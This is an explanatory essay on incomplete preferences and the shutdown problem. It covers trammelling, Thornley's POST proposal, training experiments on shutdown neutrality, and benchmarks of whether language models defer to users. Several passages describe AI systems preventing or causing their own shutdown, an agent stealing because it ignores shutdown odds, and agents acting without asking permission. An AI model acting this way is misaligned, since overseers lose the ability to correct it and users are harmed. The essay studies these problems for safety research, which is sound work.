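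Over enough choices, an agent with preferential gaps might come to behave like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this worry trammelling in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Thornley grants that something like this happens within any single tree, because one can always describe a careful agent as indifferent between all the outcomes its rule permits and as preferring each of them to the rest. In the career tree, that description is A ∼ B, with both above A−. But the description can change with the tree. If a better-paid law job, A+, were also available, DSM would permit A+ and B and exclude A, so the description would put B above A. No single ranking fits both trees, since it would have to put B both level with A and above it.

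Petersen made up the term "trammelling". Wentworth wrote in *What's hard about the shutdown problem* that he had learnt it from Petersen, and was told in reply that it wasn't standard. Readers guessed that it came from the economist Philip Trammell, or from the trammel, a kind of fishing net. *Why Not Subagents?* had raised the worry before the term existed, arguing that a committee of members with vetoes would bargain its way to a single utility function.

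### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

Petersen and Eric Chen think that an agent that knows its decision tree isn't trammelled at all. They start from Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent actually makes. Someone indifferent between two mugs may take either and needn't take the blue one. If they do take it, that doesn't show they preferred it.

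By this standard, the person doesn't lose a gap when they take B over A−, because DSM never permitted the plan that ends in A−. Taking B carries out one of the two plans that DSM did permit.

Petersen and Chen compare this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still picked its direction arbitrarily, which is all that the gap in its preferences requires.

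The same point holds for complete rankings. Five of them agree with the person's preferences, by Petersen's count in a case with the same structure: B may rank above A, level with A, between A and A−, level with A−, or below both. Once the person lets A lapse, an observer who assumes that they rank everything can rule out the three rankings that put A above B. The other two put B above A−, so the observer correctly predicts that the person will take B. Petersen and Chen accept that such predictions work from then on, but reply that the predictions describe how the agent will finish its plan, not its attitude when it picked the plan.

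The agent might reach the end of the tree and then face new choices. If it gave that possibility any probability, the new choices were already in its tree, behind a chance event, and its plan covers them. For example, someone who thinks the firm might call back next year has a plan for the call. The same is true of an agent that isn't sure which tree it faces, because we can represent its uncertainty as a larger tree that starts with a chance event.

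Petersen gives a conceptual argument for this, not a theorem. It depends on treating everything the agent ever expects to face as one decision tree, so one arbitrary pick at the start could settle much of the agent's later behaviour.

### Options the agent had not imagined

The argument doesn't cover an agent that discovers an option it had given no probability, because none of its plans accounted for that option. Petersen proves several results about such agents, all for trees without chance events. In these trees, an outcome the agent thought was final can lead to further choices.

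Discovering new routes to outcomes the agent already knew about leaves its choice as free as before (Proposition 7). Suppose the person knows of A, A− and B, picks B, and then finds that they could still swap it for A. They may keep B or swap. If they could swap it only for A−, they must keep B, but the discovery has not narrowed their choice, because DSM had excluded A− from the start.

Trammelling can occur when the agent learns of new outcomes. Suppose the person knows only of A and B, picks B, and then unexpectedly learns that they can swap B for A−. Petersen extends DSM to such cases by also forbidding the agent to pick anything worse than an option it knew it could have had. A− is worse than A, so the person must keep B. This time they never picked a plan that ruled out A−, since they didn't know about it. B has become mandatory over an option that is incomparable with it, and Petersen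 accepts that this is trammelling.

Proposition 8 limits how far trammelling can go. An agent with transitive preferences may still pick any option from a menu if no two options on it are comparable and none is worse than any outcome the agent has come across. Proposition 9 gives a minimum number of such options when outcomes fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. However large the tree grows, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

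Consider an agent that can compare jobs only within the same profession, where it prefers the higher salary. Each time it chooses a job, it expects that choice to be its last, but then new jobs become available. It can always keep the job it has.

| Round | Current job | New jobs | Permissible | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | law €40,000, clarinet €38,000 | both | clarinet €38,000 |
| 2 | clarinet €38,000 | law €39,000 | clarinet only | clarinet €38,000 |
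| 3 | clarinet €38,000 | law €42,000, teaching €37,000 | all three | teaching €37,000 |
| 4 | teaching €37,000 | law €41,000, clarinet €39,000 | teaching or clarinet | teaching €37,000 |

In round 2 the agent must refuse a law job, even though it can't compare it with the clarinet, because it has already turned down a better-paid law job. It must refuse law again in round 4 for the same reason. But it never has to refuse the best job it has seen in a profession. If a fifth round offered law at €42,000, the clarinet at €39,000 and teaching at €37,000, it could take any of them. Since there are three professions, there are always at least three such jobs.

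The person in the career example can compare law with the clarinet once the salary has changed by more than €10,000, so the two careers don't form the separate classes that Proposition 9 requires, and only Proposition 8 applies. Proposition 9 suits agents whose gaps no amount of money could close. Thornley wants to build AI systems of this kind, with a gap between any two outcomes in which the system shuts down at different times.

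The results also count outcomes, not how often the agent will get to choose between them. Suppose the agent in the table works as a clarinettist and gets one law offer a year. Each offer is unexpected, and its salary is drawn afresh from the same range. The agent may take an offer only if no earlier one paid more. The tenth offer has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. So the agent keeps its gap forever, but before long it turns down nearly every law job, just as an agent that preferred the clarinet would. Petersen concludes that full completion won't occur, but leaves open whether gaps will disappear in a way that matters.

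### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth, commenting on Petersen's post, argued that its definition of trammelling leaves out the real problem. As he understands DSM, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, though nobody knows beforehand which preferences those will be. On this view, DSM only moves all the trammelling to the first moment.

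Wentworth has in mind an AI system that people want to be able to switch off. If DSM permits one plan in which someone presses the off button and another in which nobody does, the system may pick either, then carry it out by pressing the button itself or by stopping its operators from pressing it. The operators would object to this interference even if they didn't mind which plan the system picked.

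Petersen answered that a single pick doesn't complete the agent's preferences. An agent that picks B from {A, A+, B} might pick A+ next time, so it doesn't prefer B to A+. By the souring test it isn't indifferent between them either, since it may still pick A over B when A+ isn't available. Petersen is right about the agent's preferences when it chooses, but this doesn't answer Wentworth's complaint about what the agent does next.

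Petersen also explained why permissibility at the start matters. An agent that regards several outcomes as permissible doesn't mind which of them it gets, so it has no reason to give anything up to make one of them more likely. Petersen agreed with Wentworth that this isn't enough to make an AI system safe to switch off, and said that Thornley's proposal adds requirements.

It needs them, because an agent can have no reason to pay without having a reason not to. Suppose that a fair coin will decide between law and the clarinet, which gives expected scores of (5, 5). For €1,000, the person can have the coin weighted so that it gives them the clarinet nine times in ten. Paying gives expected scores of (0, 8). They have no preference between these gambles, so DSM permits them to pay. Someone who was indifferent between the careers would never pay, since they would lose €1,000 and gain nothing.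 By "no preference" between two options, Wentworth means that the agent won't give up either to get the other, while Petersen means only that it may pick either.

DSM can even require an agent to cross a gap. An agent that can swap A for B and then B for A+ must accept B, because keeping A would leave it with something worse than the A+ it could have had. It may then keep B or swap again. If B stands for outcomes in which someone presses the off button, the agent has to cause a press. When outcomes are uncertain, it could cause a press in some situations and prevent one in others, as in the randomised pizza contract, and so improve its prospects without changing the overall odds of a press. A commenter on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* asked why this would be bad if the odds stay the same. The reply was that people want to decide when to press the button, so a system that causes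 presses they don't want and blocks presses they do want harms them in both cases.

### Thornley's answer

Thornley accepts that agents that avoid money pumps get trammelled, but replies that trammelling only turns gaps into strict preferences. It can't remove or reverse a strict preference that the agent already has. So designers should make the system strictly prefer to leave the button alone. Thornley's principle is that the system prefers one action to another if the first is at least as good for every time at which a shutdown might come, and better for some time. His example compares two actions:

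| Action | Shutdown at time 2 | Shutdown at time 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | utility 1 (probability 90%) | utility 3 (probability 10%) |
| Block the button | utility 0 (probability 10%) | utility 2 (probability 90%) |

A system that maximised expected utility would block the button, since blocking it has an expected utility of 1.8 and leaving it alone has 1.2. Thornley's system would leave it alone, which gives 1 more utility whether the shutdown comes early or late. Before any trammelling, the system has a preferential gap between an early shutdown with utility 1 and a late one with utility 2. Trammelling could make it block the button only if an earlier choice between exactly those two outcomes had turned the gap into a preference for the late shutdown. For that to happen, Thornley argues, the system would first have to assign zero probability to the other outcomes in the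 table and later assign them some. He expects competent agents not to revise their beliefs like this.

But an agent that discovers an option it had never imagined does something very similar, and Petersen finds trammelling in those cases, so Thornley's defence is weakest where it is most needed. The defence also assumes that interfering with the button always leaves the system worse off in some way, which may be false for a system with spare computing time.

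### A complete agent of equal ability

Even if the agent keeps its gaps, one might ask why a capable agent would have any. Anyone who can build an agent that follows DSM could instead build one with fixed weights on its utility functions. That agent would avoid waste just as well, would be simpler, and wouldn't have to remember what it had turned down. So Petersen's theorems show that a capable agent can have gaps, but they give no reason to expect that it will.

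This objection has some force as a prediction about AI systems. Wentworth suspects that training with a single reward score can't encourage a gap, so designers would have to aim for one deliberately. But the objection gives them little reason not to. They want a system that will use resources to get better results whether or not someone presses the button, but won't use resources to affect whether anyone does. An agent with complete preferences can't behave like that, even if it is equally capable at everything else. The objection does show that gaps don't make an agent's goals any better. A powerful system that follows DSM would still tend to get what it wants, which may not be what its designers want.

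### How to tell whether a gap has survived

Consistent choices are poor evidence that an agent has filled a gap in its preferences. Psychologists have found that people often put an arbitrary price on something unfamiliar and then price other things consistently with it, a pattern known as coherent arbitrariness. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses a rational analysis of incomplete preferences to explain this pattern, as well as people's attachment to the status quo and to sunk costs. If that explanation is right, people with incomplete preferences will often seem to have complete ones.

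A tester can find a gap by turning the souring test into a series of choices. If an agent takes A− when it could have B, takes B when it could have A, and always takes A over A−, no complete and transitive ranking fits its choices.

The order of the offers matters. An agent that has turned down A won't take A− under DSM, so a tester who offers A or B, and then B or A−, can never see this pattern. A better test starts with a choice between A− and B, and then offers A or B without warning. (With warning, even an agent with complete preferences might take A−, knowing that it could swap it later.) The agent can then take A− followed by B without ending up with something worse than it could have had. If it picks at random whenever it has no preference, it will do so one time in four, so the tester needs several runs, ideally with fresh copies of the agent.

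A test that uses payments is closer to what Wentworth cares about. Suppose the agent refuses to pay €100 to swap A− for B and refuses to pay €100 to swap B for A, but pays €100 to swap A− for A. If its preferences were complete, B could be worth at most €100 more to it than A−, and A at most €100 more than B. A would then be worth at most €200 more than A−, but it is worth €1,000 more. When the agent has already made many choices, the test should use the best version of each option it has come across and sourings that are new to it, with the soured version offered first.

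All this assumes that the tester can decide what to offer. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) considers testers who must work with whatever choices they observe. If preferences aren't assumed to be complete, checking whether those choices fit any set of preferences becomes computationally hard.

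## Training agents to lack a preference about when they are shut down

Elliott Thornley, who argued that agents with preferential gaps can escape money pumps, wants designers to give AI systems such a gap on purpose, so that they pursue their goals well but use no resources to cause or prevent their own shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), last revised in July 2026, Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters before it shuts down, and its length is the time that takes.

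Suppose an agent is writing a legal brief, which someone will score from 0 to 10, and the agent may shut down early or late. Under POST, it prefers a score of 9 to a score of 7 if both come with a late shutdown, and a score of 3 to a score of 1 if both come with an early shutdown. It has no preference between any early result and any late one.

### Why indifference is not enough

Suppose the agent is indifferent between the early 3 and the late 9. Since it prefers the late 9 to the late 7, by transitivity it must also prefer the early 3 to the late 7, so it has a reason to hasten its shutdown if running on would get it only a 7. If it is instead indifferent between the early 3 and the late 7, it prefers the late 9 to the early 3 and has a reason to keep running. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) generalizes this in a simple theorem. If an agent has complete preferences and prefers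 one long trajectory to another, it cannot be indifferent between a given short trajectory and both of them. An agent with no preferences between trajectories of the same length would avoid the problem, but it would be useless.

If the agent has a preferential gap between early and late shutdown, the late payoff can fall from 9 to 7 and the agent will still have no preference between it and the early payoff of 3. Under POST, unlike in the career example, no improvement or loss, however large, gives the agent a preference between the two.

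### The condition that maximality doesn't supply

Suppose the agent can write a script that makes a late shutdown more likely. Writing it takes time, which lowers the brief's score by 2 no matter when the shutdown comes.

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 65%, score 3 | 35%, score 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25%, score 1 | 75%, score 7 | 5.5 |

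An agent that maximised its expected score would write the script, and an agent with a preference gap might too. We can represent POST by a set of utility functions, each of which adds a bonus b for a late shutdown to the brief's score, where b can be any positive or negative number. The functions agree on how to rank results of the same length but disagree on how any early result compares with any late one. Leaving the odds alone has expected utility 5.1 + 0.35b, and writing the script has expected utility 5.5 + 0.75b. Writing the script is better if b is above −1 and worse if b is below −1, so the two options are unranked and maximality permits both.

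Thornley therefore adds a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an agent has no preference between the possible results of a lottery, and a second lottery makes some of those results worse and none better. Under this condition, the agent prefers the first lottery, however the odds differ, as long as every result keeps some chance of happening. Maximality only turns this preference into a choice, by ruling out the script whenever the better option is available.

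Together with POST, the condition yields what Thornley calls Neutrality: the agent never pays costs to shift probability between different shutdown times. (The proof first extends POST from trajectories to lotteries. It does so by way of negative dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson reject, and two further conditions, though Thornley notes that trainers could also instil the extended version directly.)

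Thornley defends the condition with an example in which you get a free ice cream and the spin of a wheel decides its flavour. You have no preference between the flavours, and the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Paying would be odd, especially if on other days you spin the wheel when you could choose a flavour. The example is convincing if you are indifferent between the flavours, but less so if you have a preferential gap. Someone torn between law and the clarinet could let a coin decide one day and pay to make the clarinet more likely on another, and neither act would go against their preferences.

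Thornley also expects ordinary training to teach agents the condition. If a coffee-fetching robot bribes a barista to hand it the right-hand cup of two identical ones, it wastes its user's money, and its trainers will correct it. But while the user doesn't care which cup arrives, most users do care whether a brief scores 3 or 9, so ordinary training might well reward an agent for paying to finish the better one.

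### Ignoring the odds

Neutrality leaves many choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now (Exploit), or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running (Invest). The chance of an early shutdown is 1%. Exploit is better if the shutdown comes early and Invest is better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't settle the matter. Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, does. If X and Y give some chance to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

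Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where X_l is what X offers given a shutdown after length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. Exploit is worth 1 at each length, for a total of 2. Invest is worth 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent invests. The 1% and 99% play no part.

Adding utilities across lengths requires a common scale, which a set of utility functions doesn't have. Thornley creates one by training the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. One gives equal chances of an early shutdown with $1 and a late shutdown with nothing. The other gives equal chances of an early shutdown with nothing and a late shutdown with $1. If the agent is indifferent, a dollar counts equally at both lengths. A preferential gap between the lotteries wouldn't establish this, so the trainers have to check for indifference by sweetening and souring the lotteries. For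 example, if they raise the early $1 to $2, the agent should reliably choose that lottery.

Two more conditions complete the proof. Weak preference must be transitive, and swapping one part of a lottery for another that the agent finds equally good, with the same odds over lengths, must leave it indifferent. Within each length, the agent must also satisfy the usual expected-utility axioms. The argument for investing then runs as follows:

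1. Let M be a fair coin between an early shutdown with nothing and a late one with $2.50. Invest is as good as M if the shutdown is early and better if it is late, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to M.
2. Move $1.25 from the late result to the early one, so that M pays $1.25 either way. By the common scale, the agent is indifferent to the change.
3. The new lottery beats Exploit at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Exploit.
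4. By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

The condition against costly shifts allows steps 1 and 3 to ignore the difference between a 1% and a 50% chance of early shutdown.

Thornley argues that a competent agent never treats any shutdown time as impossible, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind. All its real-world options therefore give some chance to the same shutdown times, and Neutrality+ ranks them completely. The agent lacks preferences only between options it meets in training. Its preferences over the choices it faces in the real world are complete, but unlike an ordinary expected utility maximiser, it acts as if it were certain that nothing it does can change when it will be shut down.

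That can make it reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn a further $100 if it keeps running. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%, so the expected total falls from $100 to $3. The agent steals because stealing pays a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares such an agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail, and points out that the loss has no upper limit. Thornley discusses a similar case from the decision theorist James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to guard your car. You would rather not have paid whether or not you come back to a smashed windshield, but you should pay, because paying makes the damage less likely and you would rather lose $10 than the windshield.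 Thornley argues that a POST agent has no corresponding preference, because it doesn't rank early results against late ones. On this argument the agent makes no mistake, but the user still loses $97 on average. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it to count stealing as bad.

Neutrality also violates the independence axiom. Suppose a coin toss will decide the agent's prospects. On heads, it will shut down late with $2. On tails, it has an 80% chance of shutting down early with $2 and a 20% chance of shutting down late with $5. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will swap these two probabilities. This would raise its average winnings if it shuts down late from $2.50 to $3.33, and leave its winnings if it shuts down early at $2. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would pay up to about 40 cents for the robot before the toss, but nothing once the coin has landed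 on tails. Thornley thinks people can make commitments like building the robot expensive, and expects the agent to choose the cheapest way of making them, which overseers would probably notice.

### Rewarding an agent for varying its choices

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested a way to train agents to lack a preference about when they are shut down. Their agents collected coins in small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. In one grid, an agent had four steps, or eight if it pressed the button. The best coin it could reach was worth 2 in four steps and 3 in eight.

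The agent played the same grid 64 times in a row, and its reward for a coin of value c on run i was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is 0.9, a is how many times the agent has already chosen that length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at that length. If the first two runs were both long, a third long run multiplies the reward by 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by 1.11. The agent can't observe its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy gives each length an equal chance and collects as much coin value as possible at whichever length comes up. After 131,072 runs, their agents had learned roughly this policy, without needing much more training than agents with an ordinary reward.

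In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) replaced the table of probabilities for one grid with neural networks trained on 976 grids and tested on 200 new ones. They measured randomness by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it is equally likely to choose either of two. (A choice that goes one way three times in four scores 0.81.) They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected, given its chosen length. In the updated results, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for randomness and 0.64 to 0.67 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. Agents with the new reward scored 0.75 to 0.77 for randomness and 0.74 for usefulness. The researchers did not expect the higher usefulness, and they suspect that random choice kept the agents from overfitting to the training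 grids.

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models on written choices between shutdown times, and first reported a randomness score of 0.96. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results. For the October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, they shuffled the options and started again, training four models on 2,048 prompts. They then tested whether the models would give something up to change the odds of shutdown, a choice that never appeared in the training prompts. The choice about the legal brief comes from this test. In a follow-up, the script or its equivalent raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

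| Model | Randomness after new reward | Pays to change odds: ordinary reward | Pays to change odds: new reward | Small gain: ordinary reward | Small gain: new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Before the new training, no model scored above 0.23 for randomness, so the training did produce random choice between lengths, but it produced much less Neutrality. With eight answers per prompt, even a fair coin would score only about 0.90, so gpt-oss-20b was choosing between lengths almost as randomly as the test could detect. Yet it still accepted a loss to change the odds in three cases out of four. Cullen and colleagues take the lower rates of such choices as support for Thornley's prediction that POST leads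 to Neutrality. The rates did move in the predicted direction, but the size of the effect suggests that lacking a preference between lengths doesn't automatically make a model Neutral, at least in models this small. More capable models may satisfy Neutrality more reliably, as Thornley expects, but nobody has shown that yet.

Noise alone doesn't explain the lower rates, because it would push a model's choices towards 50%, and two of the models fell below that when the gain was small. The models still changed the odds at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their scores at one or more lengths and lowered them at none.

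### What random choice can't show

All these experiments define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. This makes gaps in preference measurable, but someone who has no preference and always takes the law job out of habit would wrongly count as preferring it.

Choices can also look random for other reasons. A model that always picked the first option would seem to choose at random if the options were shuffled. Cullen and colleagues checked for this by comparing answers to the same prompt with the options in a fixed order, and found that nearly all of the randomness remained.

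Random choice also doesn't distinguish a gap from indifference, which takes a souring test. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take the early 3 and the late 9. If it still chooses at random between the early 1 and the late 9, it has a gap. If it now reliably takes the late 9, it may be indifferent or have a narrow gap, but it doesn't have the unlimited gap that POST requires. The prompts vary the scores, which is a partial version of this test, but an average over 500 prompts doesn't show how the agent's choices change when one score drops and everything else stays the same.

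An agent might choose at random because it prefers variety. The new reward is higher for a mixture of lengths than for either length alone, so it could teach an agent to aim for an even spread. Such an agent would also refuse to write the script for the legal brief, because the script moves the odds from 65–35 to 25–75, which is further from even. To distinguish this agent from one that satisfies Neutrality, a tester would have to offer it the chance to give something up to bring lopsided odds closer to 50–50. An agent that satisfies Neutrality would refuse, while one that wants an even spread might accept.

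## What a human can add when an AI's options are incomparable

Thornley's agents have a preferential gap between early and late shutdown, and they choose between the two at random. An AI system that works for someone can often defer instead, leaving the choice to a human. The effect of deferral depends on why the system has the gap.

Suppose an AI assistant handles the person's job applications, and the law offer, A = (10, 0), and the clarinet offer, B = (0, 10), both lapse on Friday. The assistant evaluates the offers using u₁ and u₂, which rank them differently, so it has no preference between them.

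The person may have a ranking that the assistant doesn't know. If they prefer the clarinet, their answer supplies the missing fact. The assistant can drop u₁ and use what it has learnt next time. (Most formal models of deference, such as the assistance game, study this case.)

The person may also be as torn as the assistant. Then their answer reveals no ranking, and by their own preferences their pick is no better than the assistant's. But the answer still provides a decision from someone entitled to make it. A friend who can predict your vote still may not cast it for you, and your career is at least as much your own business as your vote.

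The options may also be incomparable because the assistant's beliefs are imprecise. In the earlier case, the evidence puts the clarinettist's chance of an orchestral post between 0.3 and 0.6, and a user who knows nothing more about orchestras can't narrow that range. They can still decide, since they will bear the risk, but the assistant shouldn't treat their decision as evidence that posts are easy to get. Someone who hires for orchestras would be a better person to ask about the chance of a post.

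The user might reply "take the clarinet" in any of these cases, so the assistant should also find out whether they would have been happy with either job. If it treats every answer as a ranking, it will later turn down law jobs that they would have considered.

Many users are somewhere in between, with no ranking yet but able to form one. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five language models as shopping assistants, including for users who form their preferences during the conversation. The models did well when they had the user's full preferences at the start, but none did as well when it had to work them out through conversation. Giving the models a user's past ratings hardly helped, but giving them full descriptions of the items under discussion helped substantially. This suggests that such users need to hear about the options more than they need to be asked about themselves.

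### Chang's proposal

In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang argues that designers should build machines that recognise hard choices, where the options are on a par, and bring in a human when they face one. She distinguishes hard choices from cases of uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness, in which a machine may toss a coin because nothing about the options themselves forbids it. In a hard choice, a coin toss is never permissible on the basis of the options themselves. A machine that can only recommend one option, recommend the other or toss a coin therefore also needs to be able to report that the choice is hard.

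The human can then commit to an option or some feature of it, the act of will that Chang thinks gives it new value. Or they can drift, which is to take an option for the reasons in its favour without standing behind it. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, gives the example of a hiring committee. Suppose its system scores candidates for productivity and teamwork, and the committee accepts any weight on productivity from 0.4 to 0.6. (The scores and weights are added here for illustration.)

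| Candidate | Productivity | Teamwork | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Bing | 6 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Charlie | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Delicia | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Arun and Bing apply first, and the system reports that the choice between them is hard. If the committee commits to productivity, the system makes the smallest change that puts Arun ahead, in this case by keeping only weights above 0.5. When Charlie and Delicia apply later, Charlie wins at every remaining weight, so the system doesn't need to ask. If the committee drifts into hiring Arun instead, the system records the hire but keeps its old weights, so the choice between Charlie and Delicia is hard too.

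Chang argues that even a perfect prediction of the committee's commitment can't replace it. If the system predicts that the committee would commit to productivity and changes the weights itself, it will rank Charlie above Delicia, but the committee will still face a hard choice between them because it hasn't committed to anything.

This argument relies on the claim that an act of will can create value, which many philosophers reject. They could still accept the design because a person loses little by delegating an easy choice, since a well-informed machine would choose as they would. In a hard choice, no information about the person's existing preferences settles what to do. People's right to make their own decisions could also support the design, but it applies equally when one job is plainly better, so it doesn't explain why the machine should stop at hard choices in particular. In Cherwell's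 *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in Oxford's student newspaper, Chang compares leaving hard choices to AI with letting your parents make them, which may turn out perfectly well but makes you the person they wanted.

The ban on coin tosses is harder to accept, because in the interview it covers even a choice between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream, where a coin seems harmless. If choices like that count as hard, a choice being hard isn't enough reason for an AI to interrupt someone.

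Chang also wants to change what machines take as input. Developers often use a proxy for what they value, such as a candidate's similarity to successful past employees, or adjust the weights on several criteria until the results look acceptable, according to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. Amazon's recruitment tool learnt from past hires, most of them men, and marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess club. Chang would instead feed the machine judgements about values, for example that a candidate is productive, and would build "small ai", meaning separate systems for groups of choices in which the same values matter. A widget factory and a philosophy department would need different hiring systems. But Chang allows a system to derive these judgements from evidence such as colleagues' posts on social media, which is itself a proxy, and any bias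 in that evidence can affect the judgements.

The work is at an early stage. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project with simplified "toy" models, funded by a Systemic AI Safety grant from UKRI, the UK's public research funder. Chang leads the project, and her team includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the logician Kit Fine, whose mathematics represents approximate differences in value between options instead of a value for each. Besides its work on recruitment, the team is developing an app that identifies a user's hard choices, explains the values at stake and elicits possible commitments. ANU's *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, the announcement of a lecture Chang gave in August 2026, described progress on both rule-based and language-model versions as "already underway" but gave no results.

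### Why an optimiser can't find a hard choice

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks Chang doesn't engage closely enough with how AI systems choose. Wang argues that systems with several objectives use one of two methods, and that neither can identify incommensurable options, Wang's term for options with a preferential gap between them.

One method adds up the objectives. A self-driving car's planner gives weights to objectives such as safety, comfort and progress, and takes the path with the best total. Because each path has a single total, the planner can compare any two paths, so it can't have a gap. The other method, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. It would keep both Lisbon and Barcelona as holiday destinations if one is cheaper and the other has better architecture. But it would also keep both preventing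 the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, a choice that nobody finds hard. It also can't distinguish a gap from indifference. If each of two bundles of fruit is better than the other in some way, it keeps both, whether the shopper is torn between them or exactly indifferent.

The first method allows a single weighting of the objectives and the second allows every weighting. A hard choice requires something in between. Wang proposes an agent that contains several reward models with slightly different weights and treats a choice as hard when they conflict. This is the familiar set of utility functions with its unanimity rule, so it passes the souring test. Wang offers it as a concept and hasn't tested it.

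Someone would still have to decide which weights to include. The agent also couldn't tell from a conflict among its models whether its user was torn or it just didn't know the user's weights, although the two cases call for different questions. Wang distinguishes them in principle, since only the second has a correct weighting to find.

Wang traces three problems to the inability to identify hard choices:

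- *Blockage.* Suppose that all ethicists agreed, with certainty, that no exact exchange rate between efficiency and fairness is correct. A machine with one set of weights would still contradict them whenever it treated a hard choice as settled.
- *Untrustworthiness.* Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. We would distrust a student who found that choice easy, and Wang thinks we may distrust a machine for the same reason.
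- *Unreliability.* A person who books Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by deliberating. A machine that learns from the booking can't tell which.

The unreliability problem is the most serious for deferral, because it also applies to the answers people give a machine. The untrustworthiness problem is weaker because, as Wang concedes, people have long relied on ordinary software that can't identify hard choices either.

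Wang doesn't think that bringing in a human is a general remedy. People often build agents so that they don't have to choose, and a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Otherwise, the agent must pick arbitrarily or resolve the choice itself. Wang uses "resolve" to mean going from having no preference to having one by deliberating, as people do when they reconsider their priorities. Wang argues that no current system can do this, because even systems that modify their own reward models do so within a framework that people designed. It may also be unwise to build one that can. An agent that revises its own objectives could drift away from its users' values, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Wang leaves the question open, but notes that a random pick would not be enough if we ever want to hold an agent accountable for a hard choice.

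### Whether language models notice and ask

Wang excludes language models, arguing that they play the role of a decision-maker without weighing objectives of their own. But people still let them make choices, so it matters whether the models detect when options are incomparable.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested how four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, handle preferences that don't settle a choice. For example, if someone ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above a cherry, we still don't know whether they prefer the apple alone to the banana and cherry together. On almost every such pair, all four models ranked the bundles by their best item, even when the other bundle had 20 items and the favoured one had just one. Only a few answers flagged this as an assumption. Offering "not enough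 information" as an option made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at spotting unanswerable questions about partial rankings, but led Claude to choose it for answerable ones as well.

When an agent that books things for a user doesn't ask what the user prefers, it chooses by its own preferences. *PriceBench* (2026) gave 28 language models pairs of options and estimated how each model weighed price, quality and brand. Weaker models often took whichever option came in a particular position. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, but these needn't match the user's.

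*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) had simulated users ask 25 models to make an important life decision for them, such as whether to quit a job. Another model scored the replies on how well they left the decision to the user. The average was 39.2 out of 100, ranging from 59.5 for Anthropic's models to 17.8 for xAI's. Models typically hesitated, then recommended something anyway. A recommendation may not take a decision away from someone who asked for it, but this objection applies less to the benchmark's separate test of whether models ask for crucial missing information. The average on that test was 24.2, although the four newest models scored between 62 and 81.

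The most direct evidence on agents that act comes from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which compares what ten models do in two settings. In one, a model sees a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file when the user only asked for a tidy folder, and judges whether to go ahead, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the other, the model carries out the task itself with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when it was acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in 4.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. The settings differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show what caused the drop.

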